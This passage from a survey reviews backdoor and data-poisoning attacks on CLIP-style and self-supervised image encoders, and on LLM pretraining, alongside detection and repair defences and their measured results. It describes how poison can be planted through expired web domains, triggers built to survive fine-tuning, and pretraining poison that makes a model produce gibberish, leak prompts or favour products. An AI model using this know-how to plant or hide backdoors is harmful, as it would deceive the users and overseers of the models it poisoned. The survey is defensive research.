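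Carlini and Terzis also trained linear classifiers on the image vectors of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the single-picture attack, these classifiers failed whenever zero-shot classification did, but with the backdoor, a linear classifier could still work when zero-shot classification on the same encoder failed. Carlini and Terzis did not explain this difference. One plausible reason is that the poison moves triggered images towards captions about bananas. Zero-shot classification compares images with captions, whereas a linear classifier learns where photographs of bananas lie. If those photographs lie in a different region from the captions, the backdoor may not affect the linear classifier.

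Later attacks needed less poisoned data. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) achieved a 95.3% success rate with 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M. Their captions had the form "a photo of a banana", similar to those used in zero-shot classification, while Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training data. The two groups also trained their models differently, so the captions may not explain all of the difference in the amount needed.

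The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned pairs and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 pairs, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million. They measured strength by the average cosine similarity between triggered images, which was 0.78 in a backdoored model, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. Larger models were easier to attack. These results don't show that 300 pairs would be enough among the 400 million that OpenAI used, where they would make up 0.000075% of the data.

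### Whether anyone could alter the data

Many large image–text datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. If an address has a new owner by then, that owner decides which image the user receives, while the caption stays the same. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten such datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found that someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than $60 a year.

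This attacker can't write captions, but can replace images whose existing captions mention the target. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-pair dataset and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time. This was the single-picture attack, so the result doesn't show how well a backdoor would work at that scale.

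Editors usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but a dataset built from a snapshot taken before they do so preserves it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, without obstacles such as blocked accounts, malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They proposed taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes.

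Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had exploited expired addresses in two of the image datasets and found none. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let users check that a downloaded image is identical to the one originally listed. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the most widely used download tool.

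The hash check also rejects harmless images, because changes such as resizing alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The check also misses images that were already poisoned when the maintainers listed them.

### Retraining each encoder on its own kind of data

CleanCLIP tries to repair a poisoned model by fine-tuning it on clean pairs. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that the backdoor depends on a false link between images and text, so they added a loss that trains each encoder separately. It matches an image with an augmented version of itself and a caption with a reworded version of itself. The full loss is

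λ₁L_CLIP + λ₂L_SS

where L_CLIP is the usual image–text loss, L_SS is the sum of the two separate losses, and both weights are normally 1.

They poisoned 1,500 pairs in CC3M and then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs. The last row of the table shows a different repair, in which they fine-tuned only the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. The last four columns give attack success rates.

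| Repair | Clean accuracy | Patch | Blended picture | Slight warping | Patch, true captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3–19.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| Image–text loss only | 17.8–18.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% |
| Separate losses only | 11.1–13.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1–19.0% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Labelled images | 40.4–41.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

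Ordinary fine-tuning barely affected most of the backdoors. The separate losses removed them but damaged the link between images and captions that zero-shot classification needs. CleanCLIP kept that link, but with a thousand classes, a 10% attack success rate is still about a hundred times chance. CleanCLIP also needs a fair amount of clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs, the patch attack still succeeded 53.0% of the time.

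Using the same combined loss during the original training on poisoned data did not work, since three of the four attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time. The separate losses evidently can't stop the model from learning a false link while the data keep reinforcing it.

Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a much stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP, by fine-tuning it on poisoned pairs. CleanCLIP cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

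The result for labelled images contrasts with earlier tests, in which CTRL and DRUPE often survived full fine-tuning. The position of the triggered images may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues measured the similarity between an image's vector and the vector of the same image with the blended trigger. Converted to cosine similarity, their figures are 0.80 for a clean model, 0.19 for the poisoned one, 0.72 after CleanCLIP and 0.65 after fine-tuning on labels. The trigger therefore affected the vector slightly more after fine-tuning on labels than after CleanCLIP, yet the attack stopped working. Presumably the new classifier did not learn to associate that effect with bananas. CTRL and DRUPE, by contrast, place triggered images among clean images of the target class, where a new classifier is more likely to give them the target label.

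### BadCLIP and its successors

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to survive fine-tuning on clean image–text pairs. The attacker optimises the trigger against a clean CLIP model until triggered images lie close to both captions about the target and real photographs of it. Planting the backdoor then requires only small changes to the weights. Fine-tuning on clean pairs also does little to undo it, because moving photographs of the target towards their captions doesn't push the triggered images out of that region.

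BadCLIP's success rate against fine-tuning defences was 45.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks. BadCLIP also raised DECREE's score by 0.082 compared with other attacks, a large shift for a detector whose threshold is 0.1. *Neural Antidote* (2025) confirms that CleanCLIP gives little protection against BadCLIP, although the defence cut the average success rate of the attacks tested to 14.6%.

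BadCLIP's main version assumes an attacker who controls training and publishes the finished model. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) shows that CleanCLIP can also fail against simple structured triggers, such as stripes, which an attacker can design without access to the model. This is probably because CleanCLIP's augmentations include random noise, so fine-tuning with them makes the encoder less sensitive to noise-like triggers, but stripes are still visible after augmentation.

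Newer defences are designed to avoid these gaps. *Perturb and Recover* proposes a fine-tuning method that doesn't favour particular kinds of trigger. *CleanerCLIP* (2024) makes finer changes to the captions during fine-tuning, and *Neural Antidote* tunes the text prompts for each class instead of retraining the whole model.

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gather triggered images into a compact group aligned with the target and steer the weights towards values at which small changes have little effect on the backdoor. They report that poisoning 0.3% of the data gives attack success rates above 99.90% under nineteen defences and lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.8%. In physical tests, the success rate was 65.03%. They also prove that, for sufficiently small weight changes, fine-tuning on clean data and training the backdoor push the weights in compatible directions. This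 helps to explain why the backdoor lasts, but the proof does not cover larger weight changes.

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack with no added trigger. The attacker, who controls training, picks photographs that already contain some concept and gives them the target label. The concept then activates the backdoor, so searching for an unusual patch or pattern would find nothing.

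### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

Instead of repairing a finished model, a developer can clean the data and train again. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, first train CLIP on the suspect data. They then compare each image's vector with those of a random batch of 2,048 pairs. Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with k = 16. A large d(q) means that q has few close neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour o:

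SLOF(q) = average of d(q)/d(o) over the k neighbours

If d(q) is 0.8 and every neighbour's distance is 0.4, the score is 2. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power equal to the estimated number of dimensions the data occupy around that neighbour. In three dimensions, the score in the example would be 2³ = 8, because doubling the distance means the surroundings are eight times as sparse.

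These scores need no class labels. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, a poisoned image received a higher DAO score than a clean one at least 97% of the time in every attack on CC3M. But poisoned images are so rare that the number of false alarms matters more than this percentage. The table shows how many clean images the developer would have to flag to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: flagged by DAO | Transformer: attack success | Transformer: flagged by DAO | Transformer: flagged by d(q) alone |
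|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.28% | 99.8% | 30.33% | 6.23% |
| Patch, true captions | 95.0% | 11.45% | 19.0% | 79.76% | 84.17% |
| Blended picture | 75.9% | 0.03% | 95.8% | 71.68% | 0.07% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.32% | 12.2% | 32.54% | 4.83% |
| Three triggers, different targets | 74.7% | 4.30% | 36.2% | 55.10% | 68.86% |

Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, so a 0.01% poison rate is about 230 images. To catch 95% of these in the ResNet-50 patch attack, the developer would also discard about 6,400 clean images, a negligible loss. If the poisoned images have true captions, the number of clean images discarded rises to about 263,000. Detection was much less reliable with the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on the remaining data.

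They tried this by discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining a ResNet-50 model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Most other attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The exceptions were a photo-filter attack, at 9.6%, and the one with three triggers and different targets, at 15.0%. Adding a self-supervised loss during retraining brought both below 0.5%.

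Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning. That excludes the first round of training, which takes about 100 processor-hours, and retraining, which takes about as long, so the defence roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

### Why the poison looks sparse here and dense in SimCLR

Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern in SimCLR, where triggered images formed an unusually dense cluster that a density filter could remove. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Huang and colleagues also describe the poisoned images in CLIP as tightly clustered and far from the clean ones.

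Much of the difference comes from the sample used to find neighbours. At a 0.01% poison rate, a batch of 2,048 contains on average 0.2 poisoned images, so nearly all of a poisoned image's neighbours are clean and far away. A search of the whole dataset could find more than 200 poisoned neighbours, which might make the same image appear to be in a dense group. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10, so there were hundreds or thousands of triggered images that could cluster together.

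SimCLR's poisoned images show the target class and lie among clean images of it, whereas CLIP's usually show something else, have false captions, and form a separate group. The CLIP attack with true captions is more like the SimCLR attacks, and it was also the hardest to detect with ResNet-50.

However, low poison rates don't fully explain the sparse neighbourhoods. At a 1% rate, a batch contains about 20 poisoned images, enough to supply all 16 neighbours, so the scores should begin to fail. But in Huang and colleagues' tests with the patch, DAO still ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 99.66% of the time at a 5% rate. The figure fell to 64.88% only at 10%, and examining 256 neighbours restored it to 99.98%. The poisoned images may be more thinly spread than the clean data around them, as Huang and colleagues' plot suggests, but this is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Terzis's finding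 that triggered images are far more alike than ordinary ones.

Huang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who controls training and penalises high SLOF scores for poisoned images, and detection did not get worse. But they ran only one such test, with a patch, and an attack like BadCLIP, which moves triggered images close to real photographs of the target, would test the method more directly. Grouping the poisoned images tightly, as BadCLIP++ does, wouldn't by itself hide them at a 0.3% poison rate, because a batch would contain only about six of them.

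### An accidental backdoor in a public dataset

When Huang and colleagues ranked the images in the original CC3M by DAO score, many of the most unusual were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. This helps explain why discarding 10% of the data did so little harm. They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the data, more than the share needed for a deliberate patch attack.

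They then adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that would make a model match any image to that caption. On their own model, the search found a pattern that worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. A second search, on a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset, Conceptual 12M, found one that worked 98.92% of the time. As a check, they ran the search twice on their own model for "great white shark", and the patterns worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time.

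The comparison favours the cake, because that search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. An image with a cake pasted onto it also contains a cake, so matching it to the caption is partly correct. Even so, the repeated pictures apparently gave the cake enough weight to override whatever else an image showed. Nobody is known to have planted those pictures, which fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a trigger can't be distinguished from a strong natural feature using the data alone.

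## Defences built for self-supervised encoders

Defences built for encoders can't rely on class labels, so they look for other signs of a backdoor. Which signs they can use depends on what the defender has access to. A developer who has the training data can remove poisoned images and train again, and one who controls training can intervene partway through. A user who has only a downloaded encoder can only repair it or check its inputs, sometimes with the help of other models.

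### Searching the training data for patches

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced PatchSearch, a defence that tests whether pasting a suspect patch onto other images changes where the encoder places them. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect data and divides the representations into 1,000 clusters. For a given image, the method finds the region that most affects its cluster assignment, cuts it out and pastes it onto 1,000 other images. The original image's poison score is the number of those 1,000 images that change cluster.

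Scoring every image would take a lot of compute, so the search scores two images from each cluster, discards the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores and repeats. On ImageNet-100, it scores 2,000 images in the first round, 1,500 in the second and about 8,000 of the 127,000 in all. The defender then pastes the highest-scoring patches onto other images and trains a classifier to recognise the patched images. The defender discards every image the classifier flags, then trains a new encoder. Tejankar and colleagues found the classifier necessary because poison scores alone, even when computed for every image, sometimes failed to identify the poisoned images precisely.

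In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that PatchSearch often cuts out the wrong region. When they patched Rottweiler photographs, only 3% of PatchSearch's 100 highest-scoring regions showed the patch, compared with 96% for their own method. Their method blacks out a 60-pixel square at 256 random positions. A mask scores 1 if it moves the image to another cluster. Otherwise, its score is the masked image's distance from the cluster centre, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each pixel gets the average score of the masks that covered it, so a pixel under four masks scoring 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.5 gets 0.8. The square with the highest total is the suspected patch, and the remaining steps follow PatchSearch.

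Qian and colleagues compared the methods on encoders trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. The table gives averages over ten target categories for ImageNet-100 and three for STL-10.

| Dataset, poison rate and attack success without defence | Method | Images removed | Poison found | Precision | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 0.5%, 38.8% | PatchSearch | 12,808 | 84.4% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
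| | Masking | 1,571 | 98.7% | 49.3% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 1%, 50.4% | PatchSearch | 10,741 | 99.0% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| | Masking | 2,215 | 99.1% | 64.3% | 1.1% |
| STL-10, 5%, 31.7% | PatchSearch | 744 | 98.5% | 62.5% | 5.1% |
| | Masking | 332 | 99.1% | 78.6% | 4.1% |

Precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned. At the 0.5% poison rate, PatchSearch discarded about 10% of the clean images, while masking discarded about 0.7%. Tejankar and colleagues report a lower figure for PatchSearch, about 5% on a dataset with no poison. Its 4.8% average attack success rate comes mostly from two categories, laptops (24.5%) and pirate ships (15.1%).

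Masking still assumes a form of latent separability, but within a category and on a small scale. Qian and colleagues reason that hiding the patch returns an image to the cluster of its true category. The patched Rottweilers are already Rottweilers, though, so if the encoder mixed them thoroughly with the others, hiding the patch would change nothing. The method therefore needs patched images to have their own cluster, or at least to move noticeably when the patch is hidden. Using 1,000 clusters for 100 categories makes room for such clusters, and detection improved as Qian and colleagues raised the number of clusters from 100, before levelling off.

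Both methods can miss a trigger that isn't a small patch. Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a patch smaller than the objects of interest. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so no square contains all of it, and hiding one square leaves most of it visible.

PatchSearch can miss even patch triggers. When testing their own defence, DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues let each method remove up to 10% of a dataset that was 1% poisoned. Without its classifier, PatchSearch found 11.5% of the patched images in CLIP's data, about as many as random removal would. A classifier trained with the help of 10,000 clean images raised this only to 26.9%, although it raised detection from 23.1% to 98.3% on the patch attack by Saha and colleagues.

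Qian and colleagues also tested two or three patches at once, each for a different category. They did not test triggers that an attacker designs to evade the search. On ImageNet-100, their method needs about 10 million encoder runs, equivalent to some 80 passes through the dataset without weight updates. It also requires training two encoders, but the first doesn't have to finish training. The laptop patch caused 2,390 false positives after 60 of the 200 training passes, compared with 2,593 at the end. The goose patch took effect more slowly, causing 566 after 60 passes and 1,758 at the end.

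### Intervening during training

Li and colleagues' density filter also requires training twice. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same dense clump of poisoned images during a single training run. After each pass through the data, it measures the distance from every representation to its k-th nearest neighbour and flags those with the smallest distances.

Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so the defender needs ten clean, labelled images from each class as anchors. For each suspect x, the method calculates

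MinDist(x) = the smallest, over all classes, of the average distance from x to that class's anchors

A clean image should be close to the anchors of some class, so the method keeps only the suspects with a large MinDist. Of these, it keeps those that were also suspects in the previous pass, and it repeats this until the list stabilises. A final step, label spreading, adds images whose representations resemble those of images on the list. This step greatly increased the share of poisoned images found, but sometimes also produced more false alarms.

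By then the encoder has already learned the backdoor. DIFT fine-tunes it on the suspects alone with the loss

−(average distance between pairs) + λ × (average squared length)

The first term pushes the suspected samples apart, and the second stops the vectors from growing without limit. Training then continues on the remaining data. Without the fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, so continued training on the remaining data alone did little to remove the backdoor.

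The table shows attack success rates for CTRL at a 1% poison rate. Each range covers SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL.

| Dataset | No defence | Density filter (DBSCAN) and retraining | Filter, retraining and pruning | DIFT | Accuracy lost with DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8–99.0% | 47.4–52.4% | 13.1–27.7% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.1–2.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.9–96.2% | 63.0–74.7% | 29.8–35.3% | 0.0–0.7% | 0.7–1.3 points |
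| ImageNet-100 | 49.1–67.1% | 37.1–48.8% | 19.2–27.7% | 3.6–5.3% | 3.3–4.4 points |

The comparison flatters DIFT somewhat, because the filter uses DBSCAN, which did worse than OPTICS in Li and colleagues' tests.

DIFT assumes that poisoned images lie in dense regions and far from every class's anchors. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that poisoned images mix with clean images of the target class. In Zhu and colleagues' plot for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, however, poisoned and clean images in dense regions were at clearly different distances from the anchors. Both findings might hold if the poisoned images form a clump at the edge of the target class. The anchors are also a practical problem, because someone training on scraped images may have no list of classes to choose them from.

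Zhu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the clump, but it explains little at realistic poison rates. In their upper bound on the distance between two representations, the poison rate γ appears only in the factor

1 − γ²(1 − 1/C)

where C ≥ 1 is the strength of the backdoor. At γ = 1%, poisoning lowers this factor by at most 0.01%, however strong the backdoor. The case for using density therefore rests on measurements. The main experiments don't include an attacker who tries to spread the poison out, and Zhu and colleagues leave backdoors added after training, such as DRUPE's, to future work.

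### Repairing a suspect encoder

A user who has only the finished encoder can test it with DECREE, but a positive result leaves them without a usable encoder. *SSLDefender* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues) tries to remove the backdoor instead. It needs some clean, unlabelled images, which amount to 5% of the test set in the paper's experiments.

They first reconstruct a trigger. Starting from random noise, they train generators to produce a pattern that gives all images carrying it similar representations, the same sign DECREE looks for. They then make two versions of the encoder. The teacher is a copy fine-tuned on clean images, and the student is the version they want to repair. Training the student minimises

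αW(S_clean, S_triggered) + βW(S_clean, T_clean)

where S and T are the groups of representations from the student and the teacher, α and β are weights, and W is the sliced Wasserstein distance. The first term makes the student's representations of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. The second keeps the student close to the teacher on clean images, so that it doesn't forget useful features.

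The first term matches groups rather than individual images, so the distance can be zero even when the trigger has moved every image. For example, if three clean images have representations 1, 2 and 3 and their triggered versions have 2, 3 and 1, the two groups are identical. This could matter against DRUPE, which uses the same distance to disguise triggered images and also avoids the high similarity that the trigger search relies on. The four attacks in the main tests don't include DRUPE or any other attack designed to resist trigger recovery.

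Across three pretraining datasets and three training methods, SSLDefender reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 94.6–99.98% to 0.2–4.8%. It reduced the success rates of three poisoning attacks from 22–59% to below 9%. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, which it usually was, but accuracy fell from 74.8% to 64.4% in the test of the 2022 composite-image attack on CIFAR-10 with MoCo.

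Some of the other figures need caution. Zhang and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five runs, and one attack success rate after the defence is 0.34% with a standard deviation of 1.88 points. Five non-negative rates that average 0.34% can have a standard deviation of at most 0.76 points. Another table repeats some of the same means with different standard deviations. The competing methods also did surprisingly badly. In the BadEncoder test, ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.2% to 50.2%, a far larger loss than Han and colleagues reported for distillation.

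The repair takes little compute. It makes 500 passes through the small clean set, which for CIFAR-10 processes about as many images as five passes through the full training set. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

### Comparing the encoder with others

However an attacker arranges triggered images in latent space, the backdoor must map a dog image containing the trigger to a representation that doesn't match a dog. A second encoder without the backdoor should still represent the same image as a dog. A defender can look for this disagreement between the encoders without knowing whether the triggered images are dense, scattered or mixed with clean ones.

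The Platonic Defense by Chen and colleagues builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large encoders trained separately come to represent the same images as similar. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement in these similarities among eight models, including image-only encoders, image–text encoders and a language model with vision, but almost none among untrained versions of the same networks.

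The defence compares the suspect encoder with two trusted references, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2. A small network translates the three vectors into a common space and calculates an energy E, where

−E = α × (average cosine similarity with the references) + β

and α and β are learned constants. Training uses clean images only. In each matched example, all the vectors come from one picture. In the mismatched examples, some come from different pictures. The network learns to give matched sets low energy. Suppose α = 10 and β = −5. A dog photograph with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 has E = −2, and if a trigger lowers the similarities to 0.2 and 0.1, E rises to 3.5.

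Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the gap between the average energies of matched and mismatched sets is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's representations and the references'. If the gap is γ and the energies have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation κ, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies at most exp(−γ²/8κ²) of each group, or about 1.1% when γ = 6κ. But the proof assumes that a mismatched representation comes from another image picked at random, whereas an attacker chooses the target. If the encoder represents a triggered Doberman as a Rottweiler, that representation would differ much less from the references' than a random image's would.

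The defence can also repair a representation. A second network learns to remove noise added to clean representations, using the references as a guide. At test time, it moves a suspect representation towards one that fits the references. Chen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet against seven attacks on DINO, an image-only encoder. The average attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. For two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to zero.

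As a detector, the method ranked a triggered image above a clean one about 94% of the time on average across the DINO attacks. Chen and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. They planted every backdoor, including those designed to enter through pretraining data, by further training a finished encoder. The resulting backdoors were stronger than most in earlier tests of data poisoning, which may have made the disagreement easier to detect.

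Every input must pass through two extra encoders. Repair then takes 20 solver steps by default, most of which run the network more than once. Using only two steps cut accuracy on images triggered with Noisy Alignment to 11.2%.

### When the references are poisoned too

Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence and also backdoors the references. For this test they used four references, adding AIMv2 (another image encoder) and VLM2Vec (based on a vision-language model).

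| Backdoored references | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| One, other than SigLIP2 | 59.0–60.0% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | 49.5–52.7% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Two, including SigLIP2 | 4.3–8.0% | 46.2–78.2% |
| Three, without SigLIP2 | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| Three, including SigLIP2 | 0.3–0.4% | 67.9–96.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

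One poisoned reference can do serious harm if the network relies on it heavily, because the defence doesn't take a majority vote among its references. SigLIP2 is one of only two references in the default version. In these tests, poisoning it also ruined accuracy on clean images, which would probably alert a user, though a more careful attacker might avoid the loss of accuracy.

Separately trained encoders could still learn the same backdoor, and give matching results for a triggered image, if the organisations training them scrape the same poisoned pages. Using reference encoders trained in different ways may offer some protection, because a false caption affects an image–text encoder but not one trained on images alone.

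Someone with two trusted encoders could use one of them instead of the suspect encoder, unless they need a specialised encoder or have already built classifiers on the suspect one.

### Turning a representation back into a picture

DEFUSE, also by Chen and colleagues, checks an encoder by generating pictures from the vectors it produces. The defender fine-tunes SDXL, a public image generator, to take these vectors as input instead of text. The vector for a photo of a dog should then produce a picture of a dog, though not the same photo, because the vector has lost most of the fine detail. If a trigger has moved that vector to the region where the encoder places bananas, the generator is likely to produce a banana or something meaningless.

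DINOv2 then compares the original x with the generated picture x̂ by calculating

s(x) = cosine similarity between φ(x) and φ(x̂)

where φ is DINOv2's encoder. DEFUSE flags x if s(x) is below a threshold. Comparing pixels would work much less well, because two pictures of dogs can differ at nearly every pixel. For the backdoored CLIP encoder, DINOv2 ranked a clean image above a triggered one 99.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for pixel distance.

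The table also includes the local density score that Huang and colleagues designed for CLIP. Judging by the detectors' figures, the test sets were half clean and half triggered, so picking images at random would give 50%.

| Attack | DEFUSE: triggered images found | DEFUSE: precision | Density score: triggered images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Saha and colleagues) | 85.2% | 81.0% | 51.5% |
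| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | 47.6% |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% | 50.8% |
| Patch with false captions, CLIP | 98.0% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | 59.7% |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 84.7% | 73.2% |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | 66.0% |

The density score was no better than chance against the first three attacks. This supports the view that poisoned samples lie in sparse regions in CLIP but usually don't in image-only encoders. DEFUSE worked on both kinds of poison and on DRUPE.

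With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, DEFUSE's figures imply false-alarm rates of about 8% to 23%. Such rates are a serious problem when triggers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were patched, a detector with the rates in the first row would catch about 85 of them and flag nearly 2,000 clean images. Chen and colleagues directly report false-alarm rates of 2% to 17% for medical and aerial images.

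The same problem appeared when they used DEFUSE to clean training data with 1% poison. It discarded up to 10% of the images, which removed 43.8% of those with Saha and colleagues' patch. After retraining, the attack succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% without a defence. Adding PatchSearch's classifier raised detection to at least 99.8% for all four attacks tested and cut their success rates to 0.1% or less. Those four did not include CTRL, so it is unclear whether the classifier would learn CTRL's faint pattern as easily as a patch.

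Chen and colleagues tested the detector against an attacker who had full access to it and made small pixel changes to make DINOv2's representations of the original and generated pictures more similar. The detector's chance of ranking a clean image above a triggered one fell to 78%, and adding random noise to the altered images raised it to 90%. The test used only 50 images. In another test, adding up to 30,000 malicious images to the generator's fine-tuning data, about 3.3% of the total, had no significant effect.

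Neither test covers a backdoor in DINOv2. If DINOv2 also represented the triggered dog as a banana, its embeddings of the dog and the generated banana would match closely, and DEFUSE would pass the image as clean. The defender therefore has to trust DINOv2, and would need another trusted encoder to check it with DEFUSE.

DEFUSE also needs more computation per image than the Platonic Defense's detector, because it generates a picture for every input. Twenty generation steps were enough for the best detection, but each new suspect encoder requires fine-tuning the generator again.

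## Poisoned pretraining of language models

Large language models also start by learning from unlabelled data. During pretraining, a model processes text collected mostly from the web and learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so this is a form of self-supervised learning. The loss for a document is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

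where the sum runs over every token xₜ and p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9.

This loss uses no augmented views and has no term that pulls two representations together, so it lacks the view matching that attacks on image-only encoders usually use to link the trigger to the target class. An attacker can instead write a web page with the trigger in one line and the unwanted response in the next, and the loss trains the model to continue the first with the second. The response acts as a false label, so the attack is more like poisoning labelled photographs or CLIP's captions than like CTRL. The original reason for expecting a gap in latent space might therefore apply again, because the trigger has to override everything else in the text that suggests an ordinary continuation.

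The second stage also differs, because developers post-train the language model rather than fit a small classifier to its vectors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, and in preference training it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Both normally update the whole model, so the closest equivalent for an image encoder is full fine-tuning.

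### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretraining poison survives clean fine-tuning and preference training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned each model for one of four behaviours. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted mainly of imitation chats between a user and an assistant. The attacker did not know which chat format the developer would use later, so the poison used formats from other models.

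| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts produced gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

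Zhang and colleagues define persistence leniently, counting any attack that has a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. For the last behaviour, they measured which of two prepared answers the model assigned the higher probability, not the text it generated.

Post-training prevented the behaviour the attacker wanted, but the model still responded to the trigger, often producing incoherent text when the trigger accompanied a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that safety training failed to remove backdoors from their "sleeper agent" models, but they had planted those backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data.

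The gibberish attack needed much less poison than 0.1%. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

### Whether larger models need more poison

Poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data would require a very large amount of poisoned text in a large dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They trained each combination of model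 size and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger, measured by the increase in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

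The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well despite this more than twentyfold drop. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The token count is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which 100,000 tokens were too few and a million were enough.

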